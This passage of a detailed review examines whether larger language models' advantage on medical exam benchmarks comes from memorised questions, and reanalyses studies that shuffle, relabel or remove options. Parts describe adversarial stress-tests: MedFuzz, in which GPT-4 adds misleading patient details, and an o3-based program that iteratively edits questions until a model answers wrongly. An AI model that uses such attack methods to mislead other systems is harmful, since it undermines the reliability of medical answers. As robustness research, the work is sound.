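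Six pairs are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about models in general. A test on the six gaps gives *p* = .020 for the average lead of 8.7 points. But the researchers ran 13 main tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction for this raises *p* to .068, just above the usual threshold of .05. The 95% interval for the average gap, calculated from the six published gaps, runs from 2 to 15 points. That uncertainty comes mostly from differences between developers, which range from no gap at DeepSeek to almost 19 points at Meta, and little of it comes from the number of questions.

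### What happened when the options were gone

Withholding the answer options tests whether larger models score higher because they exploit cues in the options, though models could still recall the text of a memorized answer. Without the options, average accuracy on the 2,576 questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost between 24 and 40 percentage points.

The larger models' lead grew in all six pairs, from an average of 10.1 points to 13.4. A greater ability to use the options therefore can't be the main reason why larger models score higher. However, it is less certain that the options make small models look better than they are, as the odds ratios calculated from the same accuracies show.

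| Developer | Gap with options | Gap without options | Odds ratio with options | Odds ratio without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12.4 | 16.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 14.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Meta | 21.8 | 23.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Mistral | 12.3 | 15.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Google | 7.3 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The average odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.7. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that the gap does not widen on the odds scale, because accuracy with the answer options was close to its ceiling. Another study, discussed in the next section, even found that the options hindered small models.

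Lucky guesses could explain the wider gap in points. Weaker models gain more from guessing among four options, which shrinks any difference in knowledge by a quarter. A gap of 10.1 points with options would therefore become about 13.5 without them, almost exactly the measured gap. But guessing can't explain most of the fall in accuracy, because removing lucky guesses alone would have lowered the average only to about 76%.

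Some questions also make little sense without their options. The MedMCQA question about which statement is true of the lower second milk molar has many correct answers without the list, but the judge accepts only the one in the key. Accuracy fell by 36 points on MedMCQA and by 29 on MedQA, whose patient cases usually point to a specific diagnosis or treatment.

The judge was probably not a major source of error. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts on written answers, 25 acceptances and 25 rejections, and agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. The judge also accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word.

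A more serious problem is that the models wrote much less when they had no options. Nananukul and Kejriwal say that only the printed options changed between the two settings, but their cost records show that the average number of tokens per question, including the prompt, fell from about 2,200 to 700. It fell by around 90% for Qwen 3.5 9B and both MedGemma models, the three models that lost the most accuracy. MedGemma 27B averaged only about 180 tokens per question, including the question itself, so it can't have written much reasoning. The researchers suggest that medical training made the MedGemma models depend more on the options, but shorter reasoning could have caused the same drop in accuracy.

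The drop in tokens per question could also have widened the size gap. Qwen 3.5 9B fell from about 5,700 tokens per question to 530, while Qwen 3.7 Plus fell only from about 2,600 to 1,950. The gap between them grew by 7.9 points, more than twice as much as any other pair's. The average gap grew by 3.3 points across all six pairs, and by 2.4 points without the Qwen pair.

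## Reordering and relabelling the answer options

Without options, a model's score depends on how a judge marks free text. A milder change keeps the options but reorders or relabels them. This prevents a model from scoring by remembering the correct letter, but not by remembering the answer's wording. One study that made such changes concludes that small models repeat memorised answers. If so, contamination inflates small models' scores, and larger models lead by more than the original questions show.

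### The claim that small models repeat memorised answers

*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on questions from MedQA, MedBullets, MMLU's professional medicine test and the clinical challenges in the medical journal *JAMA*. The version published in *npj Digital Medicine* that December added a fifth benchmark and reached the same conclusion. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers scored its most common answer. They then took samples of 100 questions that the models had answered correctly and altered them in three ways. Each alteration had one version that kept the usual cues and one that removed them.

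| Alteration | With the usual cues | With fewer cues |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | The original options in a new order | 26 options, most of them borrowed from other MedQA questions |
| True or false | One proposed answer to judge, with the other options listed | The proposed answer alone |
| No right answer | "None of the above" replaces the right option | Only an instruction to reply "none of the above" if nothing fits |

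Wen and colleagues graph the share of its answers each model kept and describe the pattern in words. The five large models mostly kept their answers when the options were shuffled, though those without reasoning training lost some when there were 26 options. The three small models lost many more, both with the original options and with 26. These small models did much better on the true-or-false versions than on the shuffled ones. When the right answer was removed, all eight models were often wrong, and most kept fewer than 40% of their answers when they had only the instruction to go by.

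The researchers infer that small models have the medical knowledge but don't apply it in the familiar format. In their view, the models repeat a memorized answer without adapting it to the new order, and true-or-false wording prevents this. But true-or-false questions are also easier to guess (50% chance instead of 25%), and a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will confirm most correct answers. Better results in that format are therefore weak evidence that the model was repeating memorized answers before.

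### Other reasons why a small model's answers change

The large and small models answered different questions. The large models' sample came from questions that all five of them had answered correctly, and the small models' sample came from questions that all eight had. The small models therefore probably had easier questions, which should have raised their retention. The difference in questions can't explain why the small models did worse, but it does mean that the gap between the groups doesn't show how much retention differs by size on the same test.

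Starting only from correct answers causes a more serious problem. Every model begins at 100%, so it can lose lucky guesses but can't gain new ones to make up for them. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B had scored 55% and OpenAI's o1 92%. These scores are almost the same as those of the two invented models in the earlier guessing example, which kept 80% and 98% of their correct answers without having memorised anything. Choosing questions that all eight models got right would have removed some lucky guesses, because such questions tend to be easy. Taking the most common of five answers would have removed others. Neither step helps if a model always picks A when it is unsure, because it will then pick A all five times.

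If a model had memorised the letter "C" for a question, it should keep choosing whatever option is now at C, even when that option is plainly wrong. Retention alone can't distinguish this from a guess or a general bias towards one position. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, interpret unstable answers the opposite way. They argue that memorised answers should not change after a shuffle, so large changes are a sign of something other than contamination. That is true of memorised wording but not of memorised letters, so the two interpretations are compatible only if each is about a different kind of memory.

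The baseline scores that Wen and colleagues published before the journal version also contain a probable error. o1-mini and the 70B DeepSeek-R1 model have the same number of correct answers on three benchmarks: 496 of 594 on MedQA, 217 of 298 on MedBullets and 994 of 1,511 on the *JAMA* questions. On MMLU they differ, with 255 and 260 out of 271. Three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The retention results are unaffected if someone copied the wrong figures into the table, but if the models' answers got mixed up, the samples of questions that every model had answered correctly would be wrong too. The mistake matters more because o1-mini is one of only three models in the small group, and OpenAI has never published its size.

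### Shuffling results for MedGemma and other models

Sadanandan and Behzadan studied the 4B and 27B versions of MedGemma but shuffled the answer options only for the 4B model. The two sizes can be compared on MedMCQA only with the options in their original order, taking the letter each model gave the highest probability as its answer. The 27B model scored 64.5% on 1,000 questions and the 4B model 51.8% on 4,183, a gap of 12.7 points. Memorised answer letters could have raised both scores, so this comparison does not control for contamination.

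The 4B results are hard to interpret because two experiments can't both show how the model normally responds to a new order of options. In one, the model wrote out its answers and scored 47.6% on the original questions, but only 27.3% after a random shuffle of the options and 20.2%, which is worse than guessing, when every option moved along by one place. In the other, it answered 1,000 of the questions in four different orders each and averaged 45.1% per order.

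A model that kept choosing its original letters would score about 17% after the options moved along by one place, and about 25% after a random shuffle. A model that followed the content perfectly would get the same scores if a program marked its answers with the original key. The low scores are close to these figures. The experiment with four orders is evidence against the model having kept its original letters, so a marking error is a real possibility. However, the researchers give an example of the model following position. It correctly chose option B for a question about arteries, and chose B again when B had become a different artery.

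*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model's accuracy on 200 MedQA questions fell from 76.5% to 32.0% after the answer options were shuffled, and it chose the same answer content both times on only 28.5% of the questions. GPT-4.1 mini, a later small OpenAI model, was much more stable in Hanna and Feng's tests, where only a fifth of its answers changed at all over four rotations.

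Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four leading models answered the same 100 MedQA questions with the answer options in their original order and in a shuffled one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% both times, and GPT-5.5 gained 4 points. None of the changes was statistically significant. *Medmarks* compared the original order with two shuffled ones for nearly all its multiple-choice tests and found that smaller models' scores usually varied more. But Grok 4, a leading model from xAI, was also among the most sensitive to order. Its scores on M-ARC, a small test, differed by 11 points between orders, but by only 2 points when it repeated the test in the same order.

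Such repeat runs are needed because models often change their answers to identical questions. In *MedBench-IT* (2025), GPT-4o answered 17,410 Italian medical entrance questions twice. It chose a different option on 11.1% of them, and 6.2% went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If half of that 6.2% went from right to wrong, its retention on unaltered questions was about 96%. Shuffling the options did not significantly affect GPT-4o's accuracy, but it did affect that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models.

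*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on a US law school admission test from April 2025, after all their training cutoffs, and on ten earlier tests. Shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect on performance. DeepSeek-R1 outscored its distilled 7B version by 41.0 points on the earlier tests and by 42.9 on the new one. The new test has only 77 questions, and distillation makes the pair an imperfect comparison of size, but the larger model's lead clearly didn't depend on having seen the questions.

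### Seven versions of the same medical question

*ReMedQA* reports the accuracy figures that Wen and colleagues' graphs lack. Cocchieri and colleagues took 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU and tested 11 models on seven versions of each. Two pairs of models can be compared by size: the 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss, and Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama models come from different releases, so differences in training may account for part of the gap between them. The scores below are average percentages across the three sources, with the smaller model first.

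| Version | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | Size gap | Llama, 8B and 70B | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3, 87.1 | 4.8 | 65.6, 82.4 | 16.8 |
| Correct option always at D | 81.2, 86.4 | 5.2 | 62.9, 83.9 | 21.0 |
| Options without labels | 78.1, 83.6 | 5.5 | 60.7, 81.1 | 20.4 |
| Roman numerals as labels | 77.0, 81.8 | 4.8 | 64.6, 83.0 | 18.4 |
| Choose the three wrong options | 80.5, 86.0 | 5.5 | 31.2, 73.8 | 42.6 |
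| "None of the provided options" replaces the answer | 54.4, 63.5 | 9.1 | 30.1, 42.0 | 11.9 |
| No options, free answer | 78.6, 83.3 | 4.7 | 70.6, 79.9 | 9.3 |

Changing the order and labels of the options tests whether models rely on remembered answer letters. These changes left the gpt-oss gap almost unchanged and widened the Llama gap by 2 to 4 points. Sampling error could account for changes of 2 or 3 points, but there is no sign that the larger models lose their lead. The odds ratio also rises for Llama, from 2.5 on the original questions to between 2.7 and 3.1, and stays between 1.3 and 1.5 for gpt-oss. Remembering more letters therefore doesn't explain the larger models' lead. They could still remember the wording of more answers, since all three changes leave that wording intact.

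These results also allow a better test of the claim that small models recite memorised answers. Only about a fifth of the MedQA and MedMCQA answers were at D to begin with, so moving the correct option there changed the letter of most answers. If a small model had relied on a remembered letter for 10% of the questions, the move should have lowered its score by about 8 points. The six models of 8 billion parameters or fewer lost 2.6 points on average, and the five others lost 0.3. A bias towards D could have hidden some of the loss, but not in the version without labels, where the small models lost 5.2 points and the others 2.6. Part of this loss probably came from having to copy out an option instead of giving its letter. Small models are somewhat less stable, as Wen and colleagues found, but memorised letters account for at most a few points of their scores.

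Relabelling the options can cause errors that have little to do with memory or medicine. GPT-5 mini's score on MedMCQA fell from 82.5% to 67.8% when the options had Roman numerals, but only to 80.9% when they had no labels. A memorised answer letter is equally useless in both cases, so the larger drop is more likely to reflect a formatting or marking problem specific to Roman numerals than memorisation.

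Replacing all the wrong options goes further than reordering them, because a model can no longer recognise the original set of choices. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* used DeepSeek V3 and a database of medical relationships to write new wrong options, and kept the questions and correct answers the same. The 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 each lost about 15 points on MedQA and 11 on MedMCQA, so the gap between them barely changed, going from 17.5 to 17.7 points on MedQA and from 13.3 to 13.6 on MedMCQA.

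### Why a score for all seven versions exaggerates differences

For their main score, Cocchieri and colleagues count a question as correct only if a model answers all seven versions correctly. They argue that a reliable doctor would reach the same conclusion however the question was phrased. The larger models' lead looks much greater by this measure.

| | Average accuracy over the seven versions (%) | All seven correct (%) |
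|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 76.0 | 43.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.7 | 54.1 |
| Size gap | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2 | 35.8 |
| Size gap | 20.1 | 26.9 |

Much of the increase comes from requiring a model to answer all seven versions correctly. If a model has a chance *p* of answering each version correctly, and its successes are independent, it answers all seven correctly with probability *p*⁷. A model with 95% accuracy then scores 70% and one with 90% accuracy scores 48%, so a 5-point lead grows to 22 points. Between weaker models, the lead shrinks. Accuracies of 55% and 45% become 1.5% and 0.4%, so a 10-point lead shrinks to about 1 point. Under this formula, small differences grow only when accuracy is above roughly 72%.

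A model's answers to the seven versions of a question are not independent, because a model that knows a fact can usually use it in several formats. The formula predicts all-seven scores of only 15% for gpt-oss 20B and 24% for gpt-oss 120B, but they actually scored 43.4% and 54.1%. In practice, the hardest version limits the score more, since no model can get all seven right more often than it gets that one right. For gpt-oss this is the version with "none of the provided options", where the models scored 54.4% and 63.5%. That 9.1-point gap accounts for most of the 10.7-point gap in the all-seven score. Without this version, the scores rise to 59.2% and 67.8%.

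The Llama models are limited by a different version, which asks them to name the three wrong options. Without "none of the provided options", the 8B model gets all six remaining versions right on 19.3% of questions and the 70B model on 60.6%, so the gap grows from 26.9 to 41.3 points. This is mainly because the 8B model does little better than chance at naming the three wrong options, scoring 31.2% against 25% for random choice. It answers about two-thirds of the same questions correctly in their original form, so much of the difference must come from trouble with an unusual instruction.

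Including or excluding a single version can reverse a ranking. Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 4B beats the medically trained MedGemma 4B by 6.3% to 3.3% when all seven versions count, but MedGemma wins by 24.9% to 20.8% when the "none of the provided options" version is excluded. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may have led models to answer as if one of the options is always right.

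Ordinary variation between runs also lowers the all-seven score, because each model answered each version only once. GPT-4o's answers to the Italian questions show that even a strong model sometimes misses a question on a second attempt, and seven attempts give it more chances to miss. The all-seven score is useful to someone who needs a system that gives the same answer every time, but too many other things affect it for it to be an informative measure of memorisation.

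### Correct answers with the question hidden

Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the questions and showed three of their strongest models only the options. Guessing would give 25%.

| Accuracy with the question hidden (%) | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU medical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 44.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8 | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 39.0 | 36.6 | 48.4 |

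A model would get these MedQA scores if it knew the answer to 18% to 25% of the questions and guessed the rest. Shortcuts, memory and inferences about the hidden question could all have helped. Cocchieri and colleagues attribute the scores mainly to patterns in the options but accept that some questions may have leaked into the training data.

When the correct option was always at D, GPT-5 mini fell to 39.6% on MedQA, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 42.7% and gpt-oss 120B to 40.3%. A remembered letter or a preference for the most common position therefore can't be the main explanation for these scores. The remaining explanation is something in the text of the options, which could be either a cue or a memory of the item.

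With the question hidden, the models got every altered version right on only 0.6% to 5.0% of MedQA items, which Cocchieri and colleagues take as proof that the models were using fragile shortcuts. But one of those versions replaces the right answer with "none of the provided options". Without the question, a model has almost no way to detect that the right answer is missing, whether it had been relying on cues, inference or memory. GPT-5 mini scored 3.5% on that version and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.8%, so their combined scores could not have been higher than that.

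The experiment included no small models, so it can't show whether larger models gain more from the options. The three models tested also gain less than it might appear, because they scored between 91% and 94% on MedQA with the question visible, and so could already answer most of the questions whose options gave the answer away.

### Two opposite results for free answers

Researchers who removed the answer options disagree about which models the options help. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that every model did much worse without options and that the larger models' lead grew. They conclude that options make small models look better than they are. Cocchieri and colleagues found that options lower small models' scores. The six small models averaged 63.0% with options and 70.9% without, while the other five fell from 86.3% to 82.4% when the options were removed.

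MedGemma 4B, which both studies tested, rose from 64.6% to 69.9% in *ReMedQA* but fell from about 79% to 39% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests. The two teams used different questions, worded them differently, marked the answers differently and got different amounts of reasoning from the models.

Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 discard any question that makes no sense without its options, such as one asking which of four statements is true. This removed more than a quarter of MedMCQA but only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. GPT-4.1 also rewrote the final sentence of each remaining question. In the heart muscle question, "Which step is the most direct necessary component of relaxation" became "What is the most direct necessary component of relaxation". Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all 2,576 questions and their original wording, so the models they tested had to answer some questions with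 no single right answer.

Discarding questions can't explain the whole disagreement, however. If it did, the six small models should have gained most on MedMCQA, where GPT-4.1 discarded the most questions. They gained an average of only 1 point there, compared with 12 points on MedQA, where GPT-4.1 discarded almost none.

The marking is a more likely reason for the gain on MedQA. In *ReMedQA*, a language model tried to match each free answer to one of the four original options. If it found no clear match, a second model judged whether the answer was medically valid anyway. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge checked only whether the answer meant the same as the key. For the young man whose correct diagnosis is chlamydia, a model might write "non-gonococcal urethritis", the general name for an inflamed urethra without gonorrhoea. *ReMedQA*'s method could match this to chlamydia because the other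 options, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, fit worse, while Nananukul and Kejriwal's could reject it as too vague.

Generous marking would help weak models most, because they give more answers that are nearly right. It would also explain a gain that is otherwise surprisingly large. If the small models really knew 72% of the answers on MedQA, as their free-answer score implies, they should have scored about 79% with options, because they could guess on the rest. They averaged 60% with options. The options would have had to mislead them on about a fifth of all questions, including many that they could answer unaided.

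Some checks support the marking. Human reviewers agreed with 95.5% of 300 matches between free answers and options. A medical expert who reviewed 200 answers without a clear match considered 81% of the second model's verdicts fully correct and another 7% partly acceptable. But the reviewers of the 300 matches were checking whether the model had picked the right option, not whether a vague answer deserved full credit.

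Reasoning probably also contributed to the difference in results. Cocchieri and colleagues told ordinary models to think step by step both with and without options. Nananukul and Kejriwal's models wrote much less without options, which may account for part of MedGemma 4B's 40-point loss.

Lenient marking can narrow the size gap by raising a small model's score, while shorter reasoning can widen it by lowering that score. The gpt-oss pair in *ReMedQA* avoids part of this problem because both models have reasoning training and ran at the same effort setting throughout. Their gap was 4.8 points with answer options and 4.7 without them.

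## Removing the correct answer and adding misleading details

A model that has memorized "chlamydia" as the answer can still pick it after someone shuffles the options. Several research teams have therefore removed the correct answer, while others have kept it and added details that point to a wrong one. Both edits lower scores, sometimes drastically, but memorization of the exam is only one possible reason.

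### "None of the other answers" on 68 questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68, writing out their reasoning first. The study builds on Salido, Gonzalo and Marco's *None of the Others* (2025), which proposed this kind of edit as a general way to tell reasoning from memorisation.

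PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes a question about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The correct answer is "Reassurance", which the altered version removes. To get the altered version right, a model must still judge that the baby needs no treatment and reject every remaining option. A model that picks the most plausible of those options will choose something the baby doesn't need.

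| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Drop in points (published 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 (2.7 to 18.9) |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 (10.8 to 29.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 (17.6 to 39.2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 (24.3 to 47.3) |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 (28.4 to 51.4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 (27.0 to 51.4) |

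The intervals are unreliable. Every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74, so the team seems to have calculated them from 74 questions instead of 68. The paper's text and table also differ on three models. The text gives drops of 23 questions for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-4o, but the table gives 18, 23 and 25. The figures for the other three models match. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, a press summary, repeats the figure of 18 for ChatGPT but misreports it as the number of wrong answers.

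We can't tell from these six models how size affects the drop. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B have published sizes, and R1's lead over Llama grew from 11.8 to 41.2 points. But R1 also has reasoning training and comes from a different developer. Reasoning training could explain the whole pattern. The other model with reasoning training, o3-mini, had the second-smallest drop, although OpenAI sells it as a small model. It answered 11 fewer questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 18 or 25 fewer, depending on which figure is right.

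### Other reasons for the drop

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, since the medicine hasn't changed, and that a drop suggests pattern matching. Memorisation would fit this account, because a model that had stored only the word "Reassurance" would have no matching option. However, that memory could still help the model answer correctly, since the absence of "Reassurance" would point to "None of the other answers".

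The altered questions may also be harder for anyone. Bedi and colleagues tested no humans, so we don't know how many marks a doctor would lose. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The students lost 32% of their marks and the six models lost 30% on average, although the models lost more in percentage points (26.7 against 19.6) and the students took a different test. The students' results show that a large drop can occur without contamination.

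Models may also tend to pick an option even when all of them are wrong. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that they choose whichever option seems least wrong, without checking whether it is right. That strategy works on an ordinary exam but fails when the right answer is missing. Models often failed even after seeing worked examples in which "none of the above" was correct. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, none scored above 48.5%.

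Tam and colleagues found stronger evidence for this explanation on MMLU, where they tried several wordings for the new option. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly chose the option 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", but only 13.4% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found". The remembered answer is missing in both cases, so memory can't explain the difference.

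They also trained Llama 3 8B on questions from MMLU's separate training set, including some with the correct answer removed. Its score on test questions of this kind rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions barely changed (63.2% to 63.6%). Much of the original failure therefore came from a tendency that training could change. Part of the gain may have come from the model choosing "none of the above" more often, because its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong.

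Removing the correct answer from a question can make another option defensible. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind, with the options zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus. Without "fetus", "embryo" is a reasonable answer because it is the stage just before. In Bedi and colleagues' study, a clinician checked 100 questions for this problem and removed 32. A study that skips this check may penalise models for choosing a defensible answer.

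### The size gap when the right answer is missing

Two studies tested smaller and larger models from the same families. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option with "None of the Above" in 1,200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult cases from the *JAMA* journals. Models were instructed to choose the new option if they could rule out all the others. They answered once immediately and once after writing out their reasoning. Tam and colleagues used MMLU questions that a language model had judged suitable for the edit, and had models reason before answering. Each cell below gives the larger model's score minus the smaller model's, in percentage points, before and after the edit, calculated from the published scores.

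| Smaller and larger model | MedQA, immediate answer | MedQA, reasoning first | MMLU, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 16.8 → −35.2 | 14.3 → −0.2 | 8.9 → 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B and 72B | 16.3 → 3.0 | 8.6 → 13.7 | 8.9 → 11.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 24.6 → 6.0 | 24.0 → 5.5 | not tested |
| Qwen 3, 4B and 32B | 13.9 → 8.6 | 6.4 → 8.2 | not tested |

When models answered immediately, the larger model's lead shrank in all four pairs, as it would if larger models had memorised more answers. But losing memorised answers can't explain the biggest change, which was in the Llama pair. With the right answer missing, the 70B model's score fell from 73.6% to 29.8%, while the 8B model's rose from 56.8% to 65.0%. A model can't gain from losing an answer it relied on, so the 8B model probably chooses "None of the Above" readily.

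The results changed greatly when the models wrote out their reasoning, although each model had the same stored text in both settings. The Llama 70B model no longer trailed the 8B model by 35 points, and the gap between the Qwen 2.5 models grew after the edit instead of shrinking. Only the Gemma gap narrowed by about as much as before. The small change for Qwen 3 is within sampling error. On MMLU, both gaps grew in percentage points, but the odds ratio fell slightly for Llama (2.0 to 1.9) and more for Qwen 2.5 (2.5 to 1.6). The same edit in *ReMedQA* widened the gpt-oss gap and narrowed the Llama gap, so the edit has no consistent effect on the larger models' lead.

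Guo and colleagues conclude more generally that larger models have a larger "humility deficit", their term for the drop in a model's score when the correct answer is removed. On MedQA, the larger model had the larger deficit in all four pairs when models answered immediately, but in only two when they reasoned first. Larger models also have more points to lose because they start from a higher score. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as having both the highest accuracy and the lowest rate of choosing "None of the Above", but in its own results GPT-5.2 correctly chose that option on 65.0% of the altered MedQA questions, tying with Llama 8B for the best score of the 17 models.

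Guo and colleagues also dispute the view that models fail on these questions entirely because of pattern matching. Models chose the option less often when it said "I don't know" or "I need assistance" instead of "None of the Above". GPT-5.2's rate on the *JAMA* cases fell from about 50% to 25% and 20%, respectively. The new options don't mean quite the same thing as "None of the Above", which a model could choose after confidently ruling out every other answer. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models too likely to give an answer, but they didn't test this.

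The *JAMA* cases offer another check on memorisation. Their full text may require a subscription, so they have probably circulated less than MedQA. If memorised answers caused most of the drop, it should be smaller on the *JAMA* cases than on MedQA. When given three wrong options and asked to answer immediately, the 17 models lost an average of 26.5 points on the *JAMA* cases and 23.6 on MedQA. This evidence is indirect, since nobody searched the training data for either set, but it doesn't suggest that memorisation was the main cause.

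### Misleading details with the right answer still there

In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) started from a different concern, that exam questions leave out the social details doctors see in real patients. They had GPT-4 add such details to MedQA questions to mislead another model without changing the correct answer. GPT-4 knew the answer and had up to five attempts, reading the other model's reasoning after each failed one.

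In the main example, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. The model first chose the correct answer, sickle cell disease. GPT-4 then added to the question that the family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited blood variant, was more common. The model switched its answer to haemoglobin C.

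A model might change a low-confidence answer after any edit, so the team also replaced the misleading details with harmless ones of the same length, such as describing the parents as researchers who trusted modern medicine. Of the few successful attacks tested this way, only the one on the sickle cell question had a significantly larger effect than the harmless versions. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a stereotype misled the model or that the model had memorised the original question.

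The seven models included four open ones with medical training, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. These four also differed in base model and medical training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Ness and colleagues found the smallest, BioMistral-7B, surprisingly robust. They also say their method doesn't solve the problem of contamination.

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) used simpler edits. To build their benchmark, MedDistractQA, they had GPT-4o write an irrelevant sentence for each MedQA question, containing a medical term from one of the wrong options. Some sentences used the term in a non-medical sense, and others applied it to a bystander or a pet.

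One question describes a man found on the floor with slurred speech, poor coordination and a smell of alcohol. The added sentence says his aunt's friend carries sweets for her low blood sugar. GPT-4o treated this as evidence about the patient and answered hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar.

The distractions lowered the scores of 29 models by between 1.3 and 17.9 percentage points. General open models lost nearly 11 points on average and proprietary models nearly 4. Models with higher scores on the original questions lost fewer points, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.70 for the two kinds of distraction. If larger models follow this pattern, the distractions widen their lead over smaller ones.

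Vishwanath and colleagues say that larger, more capable models such as Llama 3 70B were less easily misled. But their correlations use original accuracy rather than the number of parameters, and developers haven't published the sizes of their proprietary models. Training also made a difference at a fixed size. Among medical versions of Llama 3 8B, Meerkat resisted distraction better than the original model, but UltraMedical did not.

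A wider gap on these questions wouldn't rule out memorisation. The original case and the correct option are still there, so a model that has memorised the question can ignore the added sentence. If larger models had memorised more of MedQA, their scores would fall less for that reason too. In the notation used earlier, most of the memory term remains in *C*, so comparing *C* with *G* is a poor way to measure how much memory contributed to the original gap.

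### An automated attack on 16 models

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, combined both kinds of edit in an automated audit. They sampled 100 MedQA questions that each model had first answered correctly. An attacking program based on OpenAI's o3 altered each question up to five times, using the model's earlier responses to choose the next edit, and stopped at the first wrong answer.

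Questions could be edited in six ways. One edit replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the options was correct, and another reversed the question to ask which treatments were *not* the best. Three others added plausible wrong options, an irrelevant story, or a claim that colleagues or local policy favoured a wrong answer. The sixth gave the patient an impossible measurement, such as a temperature of 48°C, and added the option "there is false/impossible information in the text" as the new correct answer.

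The median model failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Proprietary models failed on 86.7% and open models on 98%. Pan and colleagues suggest that high benchmark scores may reflect superficial memorisation.

The procedure makes a high failure rate likely even for a model that usually answers correctly after each edit. If a model had a 43% chance of failing each round and the rounds were independent, it would fail at least once in five rounds on 94% of questions. Most models failed within three rounds, so their chance of failing each round must have been higher, but the headline failure rate still doesn't measure a drop in accuracy. Including only questions the model first answered correctly also exaggerates the losses, as in Wen and colleagues' study.

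Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Two physicians reviewed samples of three kinds of edit and judged 96% of the reversed questions valid, 97% of those with impossible measurements and 86% of those with extra options. The program kept trying edits until a model's answer differed from the new key, so it would tend to find the faulty questions.

Of the edits, reversing the question had the highest average failure rate, at 60%. The model had to name every option that was not the best choice, and a partly correct list counted as wrong. A model could therefore fail by repeating its remembered answer, or by missing one item on the list despite knowing the medicine. Llama 3 8B had similar trouble naming the three wrong options in *ReMedQA*.

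Before the attacks, the team changed one line of the instructions from "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct". Median accuracy fell only from 86% to 80%, but the scores of MedGemma 27B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout fell by more than 35%. The question and the correct option were unchanged, so any memorized answer would still have been correct. The new instruction stayed in place for the rest of the audit and may have caused some of the later failures.

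The team also attacked six leading models on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations. GPT-4.1 judged the models' answers against criteria written by physicians. The program rewrote each prompt once to make the model violate a criterion it had originally met, and succeeded 76% of the time on average. The best model had scored only 42% on the unaltered prompts, so it can't have memorised good answers to them all. The two failure rates measure different things, but the HealthBench result shows that this kind of attack can often succeed even when the model hasn't memorised an exam.

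No two models in the audit differ only in size. The most robust model was o4-mini, which failed on 69% of questions. OpenAI sells it as a smaller model than o3, which was also in the audit. DeepSeek-R1 was the only other model that usually lasted beyond the third round. It outlasted DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters but no comparable reasoning training. As with Bedi and colleagues' six models, reasoning training seems to explain more of the differences than size does.

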